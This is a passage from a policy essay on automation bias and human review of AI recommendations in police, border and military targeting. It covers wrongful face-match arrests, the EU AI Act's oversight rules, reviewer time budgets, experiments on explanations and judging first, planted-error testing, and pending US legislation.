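Checking independent facts can expose such a mistake quickly. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match and a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match. It judged that basic checks, such as looking into alibis, could have cleared most of them.

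US immigration officers now scan faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had told the committee it treats a match as "definitive". He said officers may even disregard a birth certificate that shows the person is American. If that is accurate, ICE has gone well beyond encouraging officers to rely on the app, because it lets them ignore evidence that could correct a false match. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported a border official's testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman, at least one of which must have been wrong.

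More officers may soon use such scans. ICE plans to give possibly more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status by face, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Some local police already have access to one (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

Even a correct match is no evidence that a man is dangerous. It may show that his visa has expired, which can be a ground for detaining him. But overstaying a visa is usually a civil matter in the United States, so under *Graham* it does little to justify force. Officers who use more force than a calm arrest needs have to justify it by the man's behaviour, which the app has no information about.

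### The European Union's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. It sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many police and border uses. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current official text, requires suppliers to deliver these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret and override their outputs, stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

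Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act makes suppliers mainly responsible for it, although the bias also comes from system design and working conditions. A supplier can warn about the bias in the manual, but it can't give a border guard more than ten seconds per traveller. Knowing more about AI also didn't seem to protect the West Point cadets from wrong advice.

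Article 14 has a firmer rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by their face or other bodily features, typically at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the article lifts this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law classes it as disproportionate. The exception therefore covers the officials most likely to handcuff someone because of a match. It applies only if a law supports it, and a legislature could reasonably limit it to emergencies.

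Even where the exception applies, Articles 5 and 26 of the Act bar police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on a remote biometric match. Williams's case shows that the word "solely" may exclude little. The Detroit police had a photo line-up as well as the match, so they could have argued that they met the European standard. The settlement they later signed is stricter, because it also rules out the line-up.

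Article 14 may not cover some alerts. A camera that detects guns doesn't identify anyone, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses has no clear entry for it. A phone scan may not count as remote identification, which the Act defines as happening without the person's "active involvement". A man whom an officer orders to look into a phone is arguably involved.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not protect someone whom an army's targeting software puts on a list. A police force that borrows the software for ordinary crime should still come under the Act, because the software is then no longer used exclusively for those purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says it is hard to separate national security from public security. For example, a border force may use the same camera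 network to look for both smugglers and terrorists.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to any of these police and border systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect a week earlier and postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then have longer, so a police force that bought face-recognition software this year has until 2 August 2030 to comply, provided it doesn't significantly change the software's design.

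## What makes human approval of a recommendation real?

Human approval of a recommendation is real if the reviewer would probably notice a bad one and has the power to stop it. Reviewers need enough time, access to the data behind the recommendation, and authority to refuse without fear of punishment. It also helps if they know how the software tends to fail and, perhaps, if they form a view before seeing its advice. Someone also has to check the earlier steps, because the last reviewer may not be able to see a mistake in an old database. Researchers have tested some of these conditions in experiments, often with doctors, while the evidence for others comes from accidents and calculations.

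Governments and campaigners usually discuss this as "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 for autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"), and it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it ("tracing"). A strike would fail the tracking condition if the squadron launched before the reviewer had finished reading the file, because no reason the reviewer found could have affected the launch. It would fail the tracing condition if nobody involved knew what the score measured. These conditions explain the purpose of control, but a commander can't use them to work out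 how many minutes a reviewer needs.

### How much time each target gets

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each target. That is over 40 times the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender. It may be enough time to review a fixed site with recent pictures.

The real figure would be lower. If handovers, meals and briefings take two hours of each shift, 12 minutes remain for each target. If two people also have to review every target, each has 6 minutes. Targets also arrive in bursts. If 400 arrive in one hour while ten reviewers are on duty, each target gets 90 seconds of review unless some targets wait.

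Reviewers can spend more time on targets that have a warning sign, such as a ten-year-old record or a school within 200 metres. If 100 of the 1,000 targets have one and reviewers spend an hour on each of these, they still have more than 9 minutes for each of the others. This only works if the warning signs are reliable and people act on them. Officials reportedly failed to act on such signs before the strike on the school in Minab.

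A force can also limit the number of targets it acts on to what its reviewers can properly check. If a proper check takes 30 minutes and each reviewer has 10 working hours, 20 reviewers can check 400 targets a day. If the software produces 1,000, the other 600 wait. Commanders may object to leaving good targets on a list, and sometimes they will be right, but they will at least have to decide which targets matter most.

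More time helps a reviewer only if there is evidence to examine. Someone who sees only a name and a risk score knows little more after 14 minutes than after one. Checking the recommendation may take five minutes if recent drone video is already available, or a day if a drone has to be sent to record it.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Designers often try to help reviewers by having the software explain its recommendations, but in medicine this has sometimes failed. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify why patients were struggling to breathe. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. In the biased cases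 these parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians that the model was unreliable, but the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Explanations worked better in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, tracing the AI's suggested path was much easier than finding a path unaided, and people who could see the suggested path were less likely to accept a wrong answer. The difference is probably how much effort checking takes. A clinician looking at a highlighted patch of lung still has to make the diagnosis, whereas a person checking a maze only has to see whether the path hits a wall.

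By that standard, "flagged because of the launch rail in this image from Tuesday" is a useful explanation of a targeting recommendation, since the reviewer can open the image and look for the rail. "Flagged because of movement patterns" isn't useful, even if it is true. When a language model wrote the summary, linking each sentence to its source document would let the reviewer check that sentence, but it wouldn't reveal documents the model left out.

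Showing uncertainty has had better results. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

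But this remedy depends on the model assigning lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, and a model can assign high confidence in a case unlike anything in its training data. A screen could instead show how often this type of output has been wrong in similar terrain, or clearly indicate that nobody has tested it there.

### Does it help to judge first?

A reviewer who sees the AI's label "launcher" before looking at the picture will probably look for a launcher. The obvious remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded their own answer.

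In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists working with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first seems to have made them stick to their own answers, which helps only if those answers are good.

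*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) reports a trial with 70 American clinicians that found no clear difference between seeing the AI's diagnosis first and giving one's own first. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. A third group, working without the AI, scored 75%. The AI alone scored about 90%, so clinicians judging independently had few of its errors to catch. Judging first should matter more when the machine is often wrong, or wrong in ways that a person can see.

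Having officers record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation has some value for a targeting headquarters, because it keeps their opinions independent of the software's. It also gives the force a record of what its officers believe without help, which the force can use to find out which mistakes they share with the software.

If reviewers receive only files that the software has nominated, they know what it recommended even when the recommendation is hidden. To prevent this, the force would have to mix in files that the software did not nominate. That takes time, but doing it for a sample may be enough. If reviewers judged a random 100 of the 1,000 files this way and spent an extra five minutes on each, it would take a little over eight of the 240 hours they work between them.

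Reviewers may dislike being made to think before they approve a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested screens that made people think before accepting an AI's advice about swapping ingredients in a meal. These screens reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. If a force chooses its software by asking officers which version they like, it could therefore choose the one that makes them least careful.

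### Training, and permission to say no

General lessons about AI don't reliably protect people from its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Half of them saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73%, while the doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but a large effect clearly remained.

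Practice with actual failures looks more promising. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people ran a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some participants still followed a wrong one. A targeting unit could train its reviewers on its own software's mistakes. If the software has labelled water trucks as fuel trucks, for example, reviewers should see dozens of those pictures before they see a live target.

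There is less experimental evidence on the authority to refuse, partly because an experiment can't easily reproduce the fear of losing a career. This authority matters because a reviewer who spots a mistake but expects a reprimand for delaying the target list may approve the target anyway, even if every other safeguard has worked.

A force can make it easier for officers to refuse a recommendation. The screen can offer "return for more evidence" beside "approve" and "reject", so that a doubtful officer doesn't have to accuse anyone of being wrong. The force can require a commander who revives a rejected target to sign for it and give a reason. Promotion boards can ignore how many targets an officer approved, since that number doesn't show whether the decisions were sound. Refusals should still have consequences, because an officer who rejects everything will let rocket crews fire on towns,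 but the force should base those consequences on whether the officer's decisions were sound.

### Checking before the last step

The best time to catch an outdated record, like the one apparently behind the Minab strike, is in peacetime. Suppose a target database has 5,000 entries and checking each one takes 20 minutes. Four people could check them all in about ten and a half weeks of ordinary office hours. Once a war starts and the force strikes 1,000 of those sites in a day, the same checks have to compete with all its other work.

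Automation can also remove unwritten checks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. Software may take the same factors into account, but Clark says it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision. When one program replaces an intelligence analyst, a weapons specialist and a planner, it removes three people who might have objected, and an approver at the end of the process is a poor substitute for them.

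Just Security likewise doubts that control is meaningful if operators approve only the final output without examining the data, assumptions and intermediate steps. One officer can't examine all of that in 14 minutes, but different people can each check the part they know best, such as the definition of a fighter, the score at which the software flags someone, or the population figures used in the harm estimate. The approver then needs to know who checked each part and when.

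### Planting false targets

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes is to deliberately include some in what they review. Airport security already does this. While a screener checks X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb, and the screener is told afterwards that it was a test.

Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which counters people's tendency to look less carefully for things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching pictures of simulated luggage for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

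A targeting headquarters could test its reviewers by adding 10 false recommendations a day to the 1,000 real ones. Each would be a file that experts know to be wrong, such as a clinic labeled "command post". If the reviewers caught 240 of the 300 false recommendations they saw over 30 days, their catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. If 50 of the real recommendations were also wrong each day, reviewers would approve about 10 of them at that rate.

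That estimate assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If testers plant a clinic with a red cross on its roof as a target, but the software usually errs by relying on ten-year-old records, the 80% will greatly overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. The best source of planted errors is therefore the force's past mistakes.

A month of tests is also too short to judge individual reviewers. Each of the 20 would have seen only 15 false targets, and one who caught 12 of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about half to nearly 100%. After a year, each would have seen around 180, and the margin of error would shrink to about 6 percentage points.

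Planting a false target in a real war is dangerous, because if the reviewer misses it, the force could strike a clinic. The system would have to cancel every planted target automatically after the reviewer's decision and before any order went out, and a second person should confirm that it had. A force that doesn't trust its software to do this can run the test in exercises, but the result will be too favourable if reviewers have slept well and know that it's an exercise.

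Testers can also use false targets to check whether the recommendation is misleading people. They would give the same wrong files to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, but show the machine's advice to only one group. If 25% of reviewers without the advice approved the strike and 60% of those with it did, the advice would have caused the 35-percentage-point increase. This measures harmful deference directly, without guessing what reviewers were thinking.

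### What override rates and logs can show

Forces often count how many recommendations their officers reject. This count is easy to collect, but by itself it shows little about how well the officers judge recommendations. If two units each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 50, their counts are the same even if one unit caught every error and the other caught none.

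| | Rejected | Wrong recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful unit | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Unit that rejects at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |

Both units override 5% of recommendations, but the second approves about nine times as many bad strikes. If headquarters ordered every unit to reject at least 5%, a lazy unit could comply by rejecting recommendations at random.

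Changes in the rejection rate are more informative. If a unit used to reject 5% of recommendations and now rejects 0.5%, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Planting false targets among the recommendations would show which. It would also be suspicious if rejections almost stopped during the busiest hours, since the software is unlikely to be more accurate then.

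Logs are necessary for investigating a particular strike. A useful log would record the software version, the data and options the software showed, any warnings, how long the reviewer had the file open, which images they opened, and who made the final decision and why. If reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the software's advice, the log should record that judgment too. Investigators in the *Vincennes* inquiry used Aegis's recordings in much the same way.

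Before anything goes wrong, a force can test its logs by picking ten past strikes at random and asking an officer from another unit to reconstruct each decision from the records alone. If that officer can't tell whether the approver saw the date of the intelligence, the log is missing something important.

Even a complete log doesn't show whether the reviewer was paying attention. A file may have been open for 14 minutes because the reviewer was studying it or because the reviewer had left the desk. Requiring a written reason has a similar problem, because busy reviewers will soon paste in "target confirmed" every time. Investigators can still use those entries, since 300 identical reasons in a row are good evidence that nobody was thinking about them.

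### The Pentagon's answer and the case for speed

The US Defense Department holds that humans already make these decisions and are responsible for them. The department is right that they are responsible, but this doesn't show how often they catch mistakes.

The department's main rule, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American officials have defended the vagueness by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. They have a point, since a ship's crew shooting down incoming missiles can't deliberate like staff planning a raid for next week. The larger gap is that the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends a strike.

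The strongest argument against detailed rules is that slow review can also get people killed if the enemy fires first. Delay can also make a decision worse, because the information the reviewer relied on gets older while the target is in the queue. A short final check just before the strike is therefore worthwhile even after a thorough review.

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he warned that unnecessary constraints could mean missed opportunities, and he expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. Laws tend to stay in force after the problems they were written for have gone, so a rule that specifies an error rate or a test will probably stay useful longer than one that bans a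 type of model.

Speed and review conflict less than this debate suggests, because a force can use some of the time AI saves for review. If preparing a target file used to take two hours and now takes 10 minutes, an officer can review it for half an hour and the whole process still takes 40 minutes, a third of the time it took before. Cutting the review to 20 seconds saves at most another half-hour per target, which is decisive in an air-defence battle but matters very little when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

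### What Congress has proposed

Congress has begun to address the gap, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. The 2026 act, signed in December 2025, contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The Institute for Law & AI notes that many of them aim to speed up adoption. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. This doesn't help with AI recommendations, because the directive doesn't apply to them and the Pentagon therefore needs no waiver.

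The House of Representatives' bill for 2027 would close the gap more directly. Section 1524 of the version reported on 15 June 2026 (reproduced by Bill Sponsor) would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including systems for choosing targets and weapons. Clark called this a "big change". The table compares section 1524 with the conditions for real review.

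| Condition | How a force could test it | What section 1524 would require |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Divide reviewers' working hours by targets, including in the busiest hour | No minimum, only "realistic and combat-effective" rules for intervening |
| Access to the data | Ask reviewers to find the date and source of a record | Auditability and traceability, but no duty to show reviewers the data |
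| Judging first | Compare reviews made with and without the advice | Nothing |
| Freedom to refuse | See what happened to people who refused | Ways to override the software, but no protection for those who use them |
| Training on failures | Plant errors that the software really makes | Training "to promote calibrated reliance" |
| Checks at earlier steps | Recheck a random sample of target records | Periodic review of systems and their uses, but not of target data |

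The section is unusually good on scope and names calibrated reliance as a goal. But it leaves nearly all the detail to the defence secretary, and it expressly doesn't require the Pentagon to suspend any current operation or programme while it writes the new policy. A secretary who regards review as an obstacle could satisfy most of the listed requirements with a training video and an "override" button. The bill's main protection against that is that the Pentagon would have to tell Congress twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

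The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in sections 1647 and 1653 of its own bill, which it finished drafting on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, they keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

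"Ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly, whose amendment was meant to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Much of the rest follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

The duty to keep records would be very useful to investigators, and a collection of near misses would be an excellent source of realistic false targets. The rules on intervention are better suited to autonomous weapons, which need an off switch once they are attacking. With a recommendation, the danger is that somebody will approve it, since it has no effect until then.

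The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the committee's text would have the department prepare to deploy AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, "at scale and speed". The office that would test whether all these systems work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. If Congress passes both the testing requirement and the cut, the tests will probably be few or superficial.

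Several U.S. senators also introduced bills. One, S. 4682, would require human judgment in "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" of the Defense Department, wording broad enough to cover AI that gives advice. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether an output complies with the law, and a bill by Kelly and Tom Cotton would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of the people who use it.

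According to Just Security, none of the senators' proposals fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time, information and independence an operator needs. They also don't describe what training against automation bias should contain. Trials of remedies have had mixed results, so Congress might be wise not to prescribe a particular one, such as having reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. It could instead require the Pentagon to plant errors, measure how many its reviewers catch, and report the figure, which none of the proposals' main safeguards would produce.

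Congress has not yet decided which of these provisions will become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December 2026, and the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) bears the same date. Cole (2026) reports in *Competing defense bills emerge* that the two chambers had introduced different versions and failed to agree on a compromise. The AI provisions described here come from the June versions, and the December texts may have changed or dropped them.

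### International rules

The main international text that covers machine advice is voluntary. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also test the systems and ensure that defence personnel can audit how they were built. These measures come closer to the conditions for real review than Directive 3000.09 does, but nobody checks whether states comply, and the declaration does not cover time for review or protection for people who refuse to approve a recommendation.

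The UN expert group that adopted its final report in September 2026 dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. General Assembly resolution 80/58, from December 2025, covers military AI more broadly and provided for informal exchanges between states in Geneva in 2026. Such talks can show where governments agree, but they can't bind anyone. The EU's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight but excludes military systems.

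Some critics would prefer a moratorium on AI that proposes targets until states agree on rules. Nobody would then have to prove that a particular reviewer was careless. If the software mainly increases the number of attacks, pausing it would also save more civilians than any improvement to the reviewer's screen. But a moratorium would lose the benefit of cases in which software detects a school that a tired analyst missed. It would also be hard to define, since a unit can treat a mere label as a target nomination, and the states that rely most on these systems are the least likely to sign.

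Another possibility is to use an existing rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name. It requires states to review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The treaty doesn't define these terms, but they clearly cover missiles and not maps.

Klaudia Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare*, argues that some decision aids should get a legal review, as weapons do, because software that shapes whom a force attacks, and with what, has become part of how it fights. The usual objection is that a decision aid injures nobody, and that by this reasoning states would have to review binoculars. But some decision aids rank people by how likely they are to be fighters, which binoculars don't do. A workable test would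 be whether the output normally changes which attacks take place. Target nomination software would then need a review, and a program that calculates fuel probably wouldn't.

The United States isn't bound by Article 36, though it has its own policy of reviewing weapons, and a state that is bound may still decide that the article doesn't cover its software. A review would have to examine more than the code, because whether 1,000 nominations a day are lawful depends partly on how many people will check them. If a review approved the software for use with 20 reviewers, that approval shouldn't cover a headquarters that has since cut them to five. Machine learning adds a similar difficulty, because new training data can change the error rate without changing anything on the screen.
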